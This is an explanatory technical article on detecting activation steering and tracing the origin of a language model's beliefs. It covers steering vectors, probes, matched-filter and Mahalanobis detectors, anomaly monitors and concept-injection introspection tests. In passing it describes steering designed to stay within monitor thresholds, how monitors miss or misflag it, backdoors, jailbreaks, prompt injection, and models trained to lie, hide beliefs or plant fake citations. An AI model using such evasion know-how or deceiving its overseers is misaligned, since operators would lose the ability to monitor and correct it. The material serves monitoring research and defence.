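# Detecting steering and the origin of beliefs from a language model's internal state in deployment

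## What a monitor can see inside a running model

The provenance of a language model's answer is how the answer arose. The prompt may have supplied it, or the model may have learned it during its original training, called pretraining. Someone may have changed the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, after pretraining. Or someone may be steering the model, which means adding a vector to its internal computation while it runs. The text can be identical in all four cases. Researchers who study provenance want to know whether the model's internal state differs between them, and whether anyone monitoring a deployed model could use the difference.

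### One token through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design. Before the first layer, software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Gaperon, a model of the widely copied Llama design that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) dissects, the list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line. With h(ℓ) for the activation after layer ℓ,

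h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

Attention carries information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention head reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, assigns each position a weight, and writes the weighted mixture to the current position. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and some researchers treat it as a memory that adds stored content when it matches a pattern. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the last position by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses the last position because only that position has access to all the preceding text. The serving software then draws one token, appends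 it to the text and repeats the process.

To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the server stores a key and a value for each earlier token at each layer in the KV cache. These are all that attention needs from earlier tokens: it matches later tokens against the key and passes them the value on a match. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) splits the work into two phases. The model first processes the prompt and fills the cache, then generates one token per step, reading the entire cache each time and appending one entry per layer. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes a number, the cache takes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

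Changing one token's activation also changes the keys and values that the layers above compute for that token, and these continue to affect later tokens after the intervention has stopped. The parameters and the tokens determine every activation and the output probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Only the server's choice of each token from those probabilities is random. An activation that does not follow from the recorded tokens and the official parameters therefore needs another explanation. A monitor can check for such activations by replay, which means recomputing a recorded run on a trusted copy of the model.

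### Writing a direction in, and reading one out

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The usual way to make v starts from two contrasting sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests. An engineer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h over the first set − mean of h over the second set.

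Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, leaving their average difference, which can include differences nobody intended. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, so the vector may encode the artefact instead of the concept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an example. One of its vectors came from a single pair of sentences, one describing an AI undergoing testing and the other an AI having a conversation. Internal experiments supported an outside finding that this vector may also make the model more conversational and friendly.

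The steering strength can be small. Anthropic scaled its vectors so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average size of an activation in the middle layer, then steered at 0.01 in all layers at once. An engineer can also choose to add the vector at only a few tokens or at every token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with a sigmoid function, p = σ(w·h + b). Researchers fit the coefficients w and the constant b on activations with known labels. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, where the labels recorded whether a model had read an answer in a passage or recalled it from memory.

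Probes were first used to find what information a network holds and where, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they became safety monitors. They are closely related to steering vectors. Anthropic used the same three contrastive vectors to measure how strongly Mythos 5 registered that it was being tested and to suppress that signal. A monitor built this way can't tell from the score alone whether the model was steered. If the score is v·h, where v is the vector and h is the activation, then adding αv to h raises the score by α|v|² whatever the text was. A prompt that pushes the activation equally far along v gives the same score.

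### Four routes to one answer

Suppose a model predicts that a certain coin will land heads about three times in four. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, built their experiments on coins because the right answer is known exactly: an observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

For 48 heads in 64 tosses that is 49/66, or 0.74. The model could have got there like this:

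| Route | The coin | What differs from an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The context contains the 64 tosses | The tokens, and through them the KV cache |
| Pretraining | The original training text described this coin as loaded | Nothing |
| Later change to the parameters | Someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small data set) or made a knowledge edit, a targeted change to one stored fact | The parameters |
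| Added vector | Someone adds αv during the run | The activations, with tokens and parameters untouched |

The prompt route includes several methods. Li and colleagues showed their models the coin tosses, gave only the counts, quoted a source with a stated record of reliability, or told the model to assume a rate. Their steered condition mixes two routes, since the model reads a record of tosses and also receives a steering vector. They made the vector by subtracting the average activation on records with 25% heads from the average on records with 75% heads. Real deployments will often mix routes too.

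Fine-tuning can be just as indirect. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a belief from training on the reactions a believer would have. A search of the training data for "the coin is loaded" might therefore find nothing, even if the model learned that belief from the data.

The effects of pretraining and later changes are hard to tell apart, because both are stored in the parameters and differ only in their history. A single activation doesn't reveal when the parameters that produced it were set, but comparing the parameters with an earlier copy would show whether someone had changed them.

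Prompts and vectors are more alike than they look, at least from outside. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both as changes to the odds that a model gives to a concept c against its opposite c′, after reading a context x:

log [p(c|x)/p(c′|x)] = log [p(c)/p(c′)] + log [p(x|c)/p(x|c′)].

Steering shifts the first term on the right, the prior odds, while examples in the prompt add to the second, the evidence. Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B varied both the number of examples and the steering strength, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say what, for instance, a psychopath would say. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. This is a very good fit, but only for yes-or-no answers from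 a small model. If the formula holds more widely, a single answer can never show whether steering or examples produced it, because the output depends only on the sum of the two terms.

### What it means for a model to believe something

A model's "belief" here means what it predicts or asserts about a question, and how that changes with evidence. The belief's content is the model's current prediction, and its evidence weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. This definition doesn't require a view on whether the model has a mind.

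It does require that the model's responses hang together, and for strong models they mostly do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. The test was whether one hidden number z per case, inferred from some of the responses, would predict the others through a simple rule, which for a yes-or-no decision is

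logit Pr(yes) = a + b·logit(z).

For highly capable models the predictions ranked the withheld responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

The coin experiments found incoherence in small models, whose apparent beliefs about a coin depended on how they were measured. One measure was how the model continued a sequence of tosses, and the other was its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred. Llama-3.1-8B's continuations followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, but followed a rate stated by a source with a slope of only 0.01. The numerical estimates showed the opposite pattern. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they followed the tosses with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32, but mostly followed counts, stated rates and instructions with slopes of 0.5 to 1.0. A monitor that relied on one kind of question could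 therefore conclude that such a model had no view of the coin when it did.

Knowing how a model was trained is weaker evidence of what it believes than one would expect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may sincerely believe the claim, may be lying, or may have learned to produce it as a reflex, without any sense of asserting it. Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They tested for beliefs in their own 13 models by checking the models' written reasoning and giving them unrelated tasks. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, chose the feminine forms when asked to translate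 a sentence about going to the bakery into French, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Internal evidence needs the most validation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should actually use it. A probe that scores well on a test set meets at most the first condition. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors reading activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models (0.50 is chance). For now, consistent behaviour across many different tasks is the best reason to attribute a belief, with activations and training history as supporting evidence.

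### Who sees what

The operator runs the model, so it can read activations, inspect the parameters and keep telemetry (records of model versions, prompts, random seeds and settings). Until recently, most tools for reading activations suited offline research and did not run inside the software that serves live traffic. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does, including for the serving engine vLLM. A probe can run as a step in generation and abort a request before the next token, or run in parallel without delaying the response. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts probes with text monitors, which are separate language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, so it can score every token as it appears.

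Storing all the layer activations of a Gaperon-sized model means keeping 131,072 numbers per token, so operators have reason to sample. Anthropic sampled 300 tokens per transcript when it measured test awareness. A company that hosts a downloaded model may also not know what someone did to its parameters before the download, even if it logs every request.

The customer sees only text and has no internal state to check, so a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls this a "trust asymmetry". Statistical tests on the text help detect such substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its mistakes are repeatable, and compares the answers with those of a reference copy. In a trial, the method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no alarm on 16 unchanged models. It then flagged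 7 of 28 commercial endpoints.

A flag does not identify its cause, though. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asked providers' models for random numbers and strings, and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same model. The causes were lower-precision parameters and different low-level code. A customer who suspected steering could easily mistake such differences for its effects.

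### Reasons to ask

Customers have had reason to care about hidden interventions since June 2026, when the original system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 disclosed that the company would limit the model's usefulness on requests about building frontier AI, in ways "not visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic named three methods, all among the four routes in the coin example: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. The company put the affected share of traffic at roughly 0.03%. After researchers protested, it apologised and made the safeguard visible, and such requests now fall back to another model.

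Planted facts and habits are a second worry, and they take little data to create. Cooney and colleagues trained each of their models on about 2,000 synthetic questions mixed with ordinary trivia. One model produces fake academic citations when the subject is AI safety, and another subtly promotes itself over its competitors.

Even without an adversary, a company may need to know where an answer came from. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare, under a rule that did not exist, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. Brink and colleagues argue that knowing the source of the answer would have let the airline check it against official policy.

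Safety testers also use steering. Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal signs of test awareness in 200 scenarios to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less inclined to think it was being tested. It clearly did with one of the three vectors. But the testers also steered with five control vectors, made from sentence pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, and some of these affected misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. Some of the change may therefore come from steering itself, and the results would be even harder to interpret if the model could detect the steering.

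Finally, the origin of a belief affects how the model should update it. If the model estimated the probability of heads as 0.74 from 64 tosses, a long run of tails should lower that estimate. The probability should stay the same if the operator instructed the model to treat it as exactly 0.74 regardless of any observations.

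## How an added vector shows up in activations

Steering shifts an activation by αv. Whether a monitor can detect the shift depends on how much ordinary activations vary in that direction. For example, a shift of two units is hard to detect if ordinary text moves the activation by ten units, but easy to detect if ordinary text moves it by half a unit. Basic statistics can quantify this relationship and how much harder detection becomes when the operator doesn't know which vector to look for.

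### When the operator knows the vector

Suppose ordinary activations at some layer follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Steering shifts the whole distribution and leaves its shape alone, so the monitor has to choose between two hypotheses:

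ordinary: h′ ~ N(μ, Σ)

steered: h′ ~ N(μ + αv, Σ)

By a classic result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test compares how probable the observed activation is under each hypothesis. No other test catches more steered activations at the same false-positive rate. For two Gaussians with the same Σ, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

log [p(h′ | steered)/p(h′ | ordinary)] = α·vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ) − ½α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

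The last term does not depend on the activation. The monitor therefore only needs to compute

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and raise a flag when s exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a matched filter, and use it in radar to pick a pulse of known shape out of noise. The operator doesn't need to know the strength, since the same statistic is best for every positive α.

On ordinary activations, s has mean zero and variance vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Steering raises the mean by α·vᵀΣ⁻¹v and doesn't change the variance. Measured in standard deviations, the separation between the two cases is

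d = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. To catch 95% of steered activations, the steered mean must be another 1.64 standard deviations above the threshold. The two means must therefore be about 4 standard deviations apart.

Leaving out the factor Σ⁻¹ can make steering much harder to detect. For example, if an activation consists of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, adding v = (1, 1) with strength 2 gives the matched filter a separation of 2√(1/100 + 1/0.25), or 4.0, nearly all of it from the second number. The plain score v·h adds the two numbers, so the noise in the first swamps the shift in the second, and the separation falls to 0.4. At a 1% false-positive rate, the matched filter catches 95% of these steered activations, compared with under 3% for the plain score.

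The operator may also test for slightly the wrong vector. If the monitor tests for v and someone adds u, the separation is multiplied by the cosine between the two directions, measured after rescaling the space by Σ. At a cosine of 0.5, steering must be twice as strong to be equally detectable. Language models trained to report steering seem to have a similar limitation. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) found that their detection carried over to vectors made by other methods only when the directions were close to those in training.

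Averaging over tokens also makes an added vector easier to detect. If someone adds v at every token and the activations vary independently across tokens, averaging over n tokens multiplies the separation by √n. Sixteen tokens with a separation of 1 each would then give a combined separation of 4, which is enough. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens share a context, so their activations don't vary independently.

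### When the operator does not

Without a vector to test for, the monitor can only ask how far an activation lies from ordinary ones overall. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h′ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)),

which measures each deviation in units of the ordinary spread in its direction. Under a Gaussian model, ranking activations by D is the same as ranking them by improbability. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which looks for linguistic anomalies in the layers of transformer models such as BERT, sets out the reason: the negative log-likelihood is ½D² plus a constant.

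Every dimension contributes noise to D, though, and steering shifts the activation along only one. On ordinary activations with k dimensions, D² has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). For k = 4,096, the width of Gaperon and many other models, those are 4,096 and about 90, and a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold near 4,310. Steering adds d² to the mean and also widens the distribution slightly. To catch 95% of steered activations, d must satisfy

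4,096 + d² − 1.64·√(8,192 + 4d²) ≈ 4,310,

which gives d² ≈ 375 and a separation of about 19. A vector with a separation of 4, which the matched filter catches 95% of the time, would trigger this alarm less than 2% of the time.

For large k the required separation grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so partial knowledge helps a lot:

| What the operator knows about the vector | Separation needed for 95% detection at 1% false positives |
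|---|---|
| Its exact direction | 4.0 |
| It is one of 1,000 listed directions | 5.9 |
| It lies within a known set of 22 dimensions | 6.4 |
| Nothing (4,096 dimensions) | 19 |

Checking a list of directions makes detection only slightly harder because it only requires a stricter threshold, one false alarm in 100,000 for each direction. An operator worried about misuse of the company's own steering vectors, or of a published collection, should therefore test for those vectors one by one. Even a rough guess at the direction works better than measuring the overall distance if its cosine with the true vector exceeds about 0.2. A random guess won't be that close, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016.

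These figures are optimistic because real activations are not Gaussian. If they were, nearly all ordinary activations in 4,096 dimensions would lie at a distance between 62 and 66. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports typical distances from 50 to 100. Some of that spread may come from using language models of different widths, but it is far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. If the 1% threshold had to be 80 instead of 65.6, an unknown vector would need a separation of about 50. Σ is also hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate made from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse.

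### States that no prompt can produce

Instead of measuring distance, one can ask whether any prompt could have put the model into the observed state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt could have produced a steered activation. "Non-surjective" in the title means that the function from prompts to activations does not reach every point in its target space.

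1. Prompts are countable. Each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space. Everything else is what Mishra and colleagues call holes.

2. Different prompts almost surely produce different activations. This step comes from earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues. With the right kind of feed-forward block, an activation is a real-analytic function of the parameters Θ, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, and it is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn starting parameters almost surely miss that set, and a finite number of training steps preserves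 the property.

3. The same reasoning covers a random steering vector. Write F(s; Θ) for the activation that prompt s produces, and consider g(Θ, v) = |F(s′; Θ) − F(s; Θ) − v|², which is zero only if steering prompt s gives exactly the state of prompt s′. At v = 0 this is the function from step 2, so it can't be zero everywhere, and random parameters with a random vector almost surely give a positive distance.

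4. Real steering vectors are not random, since engineers compute them from the model's own activations. But a difference of means is itself a real-analytic function of the parameters, so g still is one. What remains is to rule out that g is always zero. The proof does this by constructing, for any pair of prompts, a set of parameters at which the two activations differ.

5. An attacker could choose v to equal exactly the difference between two prompts' activations. The steered state then matches an ordinary one at that token by design. At the next token the two almost surely part again.

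Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts in practice, using three small chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered with one vector that removes refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. The first test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

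That failure alone is not very surprising, since the first position has only as many ordinary states as the vocabulary has tokens. A more informative variant of the test made the algorithm accept the nearest token each time. It usually rebuilt the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the rebuilt prompt produced the unsteered answer. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt.

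The second test used longer prompts, which placed between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added, which suggests that the examples did not work the same way as the vector. Other methods of searching for a prompt, including automatic prompt optimisation, also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

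The distance in this test covers all directions, and a long prefix changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal. The examples could therefore have moved the activation along v and still have left it further away. Even so, the result limits what follows from the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which a vector and a set of examples contribute to the same odds. That formula describes outputs, and two runs can reach the same odds through different internal states, which a monitor that reads activations may be able to tell apart.

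The theorem rules out only exact matches and sets no lower limit on the distance to the nearest ordinary state, which makes it hard to turn into an alarm that goes off whenever no prompt could have produced the observed state. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely irrational, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The number of prompts is finite in practice, so some smallest distance exists, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, too many to search. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic, although they got the same experimental results on a model stored at four-bit precision.

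A harmless difference in rounding on another machine may also produce an activation that no prompt produces on the reference machine. A monitor must tolerate differences of that size, and the theorem gives no reason to think that every steering vector causes a larger one. An operator who has the recorded tokens can replay them to find the state they should have produced, without needing the theorem.

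### Steering that stays close to ordinary activations

Engineers have their own reasons to keep steered activations near ordinary ones: when the strength is too high, the text falls apart. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the strength separately for each layer and token with this in mind. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and record the activations. They then compress these with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation (here enough to cover 40% of the variance), and fit a mean and covariance. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of those activations fall. The method then picks the largest α for which

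D₊(h + αv) ≤ ε,

where D₊ is the Mahalanobis distance to the target group in the compressed space. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic condition, aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, and the answer is the larger root,

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/(2a).

If the line from h in direction v misses the permitted region, the quadratic has no real root, and the method uses α = −b/(2a), where the line comes closest to the region.

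A monitor that measures the same distance and flags anything beyond the 95th percentile would flag 5% of the ordinary activations in the target group, but no steered activation for which the quadratic has a root. The matched filter would still detect a shift along v compared with traffic as a whole, but it would have trouble attributing that shift to steering, because prompts that naturally bring out the behaviour can produce a shift of the same size.

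The method loses little control by staying within the limit. In open-ended generation on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it corrected on average 43 to 64% of the responses that lacked the desired behaviour, compared with 26 to 41% for an ordinary steering vector at a fixed strength of 1. On Gemma-2-2B, allowing a larger distance improved control only slightly.

The method might still leave traces. The compression drops 60% of the variance, and v may be noticeable in the discarded directions. Because the method always uses the largest permitted strength, steered activations should cluster at the edge of the region on every token, while ordinary ones spread throughout it. Vogels and colleagues aimed for fluent text and tested no detector, so it isn't known whether a monitor could use either trace.

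A straight line may be the wrong path to begin with. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Adding a vector that leads from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle of the loop, where ordinary activations are rare. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit a smooth curve through the average activation for each day and move along the curve instead. If u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve and the function c turns a position into an activation, the two paths are

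straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: c((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

with t running from 0 to 1. On the curved path, the model's answer passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token becomes more likely than any day. To measure this, the researchers added up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from its natural ones along each path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line, and over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages) the curved path did better by an average factor of 2.8.

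The two paths start and end at the same activations, so the advantage exists only in between. Wurgaft and colleagues compared outputs and did not test whether a monitor reading activations could detect either kind of steering. Following the curve should make an alarm based on distance less likely to go off, but it might make the activations unusual in another way. The curve runs through averages, which lack most of the scatter of individual activations, and in thousands of dimensions an activation can be suspicious because it lies too close to the centre.

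Steering that is too strong is much easier to recognise. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.4 million steered responses from three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled the steering in each response as too weak (the concept doesn't appear), successful, or too strong (the response no longer addresses the prompt coherently). The researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the first few tokens. They generated those tokens with steering, ran the same tokens through the model without it, and compared the activations. The classifier's features included the size of the change in activations and its cosine with v.

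The classifier recognised 87 to 93% of the steering attempts that were too strong and 68 to 77% of those that were too weak. It confused successful attempts with weak ones in 20 to 37% of cases. The first two generated tokens accounted for over 75% of its predictive power, and the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

A monitor couldn't use this classifier as it stands, because the classifier needs the steering vector and an unsteered run of the same tokens. Comparing activations with that unsteered run would already reveal steering without a classifier. The experiment also classified only attempts known to involve steering, so it gives no false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Still, the recall figures fit the fluency results. Excessive steering distorts activations in a recognisable way, and a monitor trained only on such cases would probably miss steering that works.

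### Published anomaly scores and what they were tested on

Several groups have built detectors that learn what ordinary activations look like and flag anything unusual, but hardly any have tested them on steering. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) is an exception, though it is mainly about attacks. It tries to detect vectors injected by tampered model code by measuring how similar each layer's activations are to the next layer's.

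Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, also compare neighbouring layers. Their score uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. For each layer ℓ it takes the difference

δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ),

subtracts the ordinary mean of each number, divides by its ordinary standard deviation, and computes the length of the result:

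s(ℓ) = |(δ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))/σ(ℓ)|.

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the numbers vary together, so it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each number instead of a full covariance matrix. After rescaling, the scores of all the layers form a list z with one entry per layer, 28 to 48 in the models tested. A second Mahalanobis distance combines them:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀP(z − z̄)).

Here z̄ is the ordinary average and P is the inverse covariance of the layer scores, which the method estimates with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction for small samples. Calibration uses only 200 clean examples. To set the threshold, the method scores each example against the other 199 and takes the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

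The tests covered backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that training has planted and a trigger sets off. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model has to process. Across 14 backdoor set-ups per model, the detector missed an average of 0.9% of triggered inputs on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. The last two averages rise to 6.8% and 9.4% if they include a set-up on each model that Min and colleagues excluded because the backdoor behaviour also appeared without the trigger. The detector caught 92 to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and every prompt injection made of ordinary text. It did less well on malicious code hidden among other code, catching 43% on Llama-3-8B.

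The detector's main weakness is false alarms. In the backdoor tests, it blocked 12.5 to 15.7% of clean inputs.

Min and colleagues did not test added vectors. Their score looks well suited to them in one respect, because adding αv to one layer's output changes the difference between that layer and the previous one by exactly αv. Differences between layers probably vary less than the running total, so the vector should be easier to detect in them. However, each s(ℓ) is still an overall distance in thousands of dimensions, which makes it noisy. The detector also uses only the end of the prompt, so it would miss a vector added only after generation starts.

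Reducing the number of dimensions is one way to cut the noise. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Typically about 100 of 16,384 features are active at once, and safe texts with similar content tend to share the same ones. The researchers sorted safe examples into clusters and found that, for at least half of the clusters in LLaMA3-8B, 22 dimensions (the number in the table's third row) were enough to cover 90% of the variation.

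The simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors keeps only the features most often active across the safe data. It finds the cluster centre nearest to a new activation and adds up the absolute differences between the two over those features. The more elaborate version learns a small reconstruction model for each cluster and measures how badly it reproduces the activation. They tested both detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks, but not on steering, using the activation at the last token of the model's response.

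On LLaMA3-8B, the simple version scored a random unsafe example above a random safe one 93.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. At a 5% false-positive rate, the simple version caught 46% of unsafe examples and the plain distance caught 41%. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 90%. The simple version's advantage over the plain distance varied by model, and on Gemma 4 26B it did worse.

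The simple version can miss some steering because it discards rarely used features, so a vector that activated only those would leave the score unchanged. The reconstruction version should be safer, because it compares the whole activation with its reconstruction. One of the scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) instead counts the features that are active on a new input but never were on trusted data. This seems promising for detecting unusual vectors, but the paper tested it on the odd behaviours of specially fine-tuned models, and none of the paper's detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, worked across all models and tasks.

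MOOD, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, covers the widest range of failures. It tests whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. The seven test sets are jailbreaks, lying about failed tool calls, hiding tool calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user, and none involves an added vector. The researchers trained a safety classifier on a restricted data set, then combined its score with a Mahalanobis distance computed from the classifier's own final-layer activations. They did not read the activations of the model that wrote the responses, so even a good result would be weak evidence about whether steering is visible inside that model.

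With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average, and the combination caught 44.8%. The improvement was largest for jailbreaks, where the detection rate rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. For insecure code, it rose from 0% to 1.8%.

The same thresholds produced many false positives on unfamiliar harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combination flagged 98.4% of them. Chen and colleagues found that the simple detector's false-positive rate on new kinds of harmless text ranged from 12 to 92%, depending on the model. A distance-based detector flags anything unfamiliar, and most unfamiliar traffic does not involve steering.

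Both groups reduced false alarms with a small amount of extra data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. Chen and colleagues adjusted the score for each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which brought false alarms down to 4.1% or less. Using this adjustment to detect steering would require examples of steered activations. If an operator instead updates the reference data from live traffic, and some of that traffic is already steered, the detector will come to treat those activations as ordinary.

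## Whether a model can report that it is being steered

An outside detector has to use a stored sample to estimate what ordinary activations look like. A steered model may have an advantage, because its later layers already process each activation together with the text that came before it. If those layers respond differently to an added vector than to ordinary text, the difference could affect the output, and an operator could detect steering by asking the model. Several groups have tried this since 2025.

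### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025) introduced the standard experiment, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and ran it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Each steering vector represents one word. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded the activation at the last token before the response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Steering started just before this question and continued throughout the response.

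Another language model graded the responses. A successful response had to be coherent and had to report an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because steered models tend to talk about the injected concept anyway. If a model writes "bread" for no apparent reason and then infers from its own words that something is wrong, anyone reading the text could have inferred the same. The information must reach the report from inside the model, without passing through text it has already written, a requirement Lindsey calls internality.

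Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. That is about ten successes in 50 trials, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results slightly inflates the rate. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

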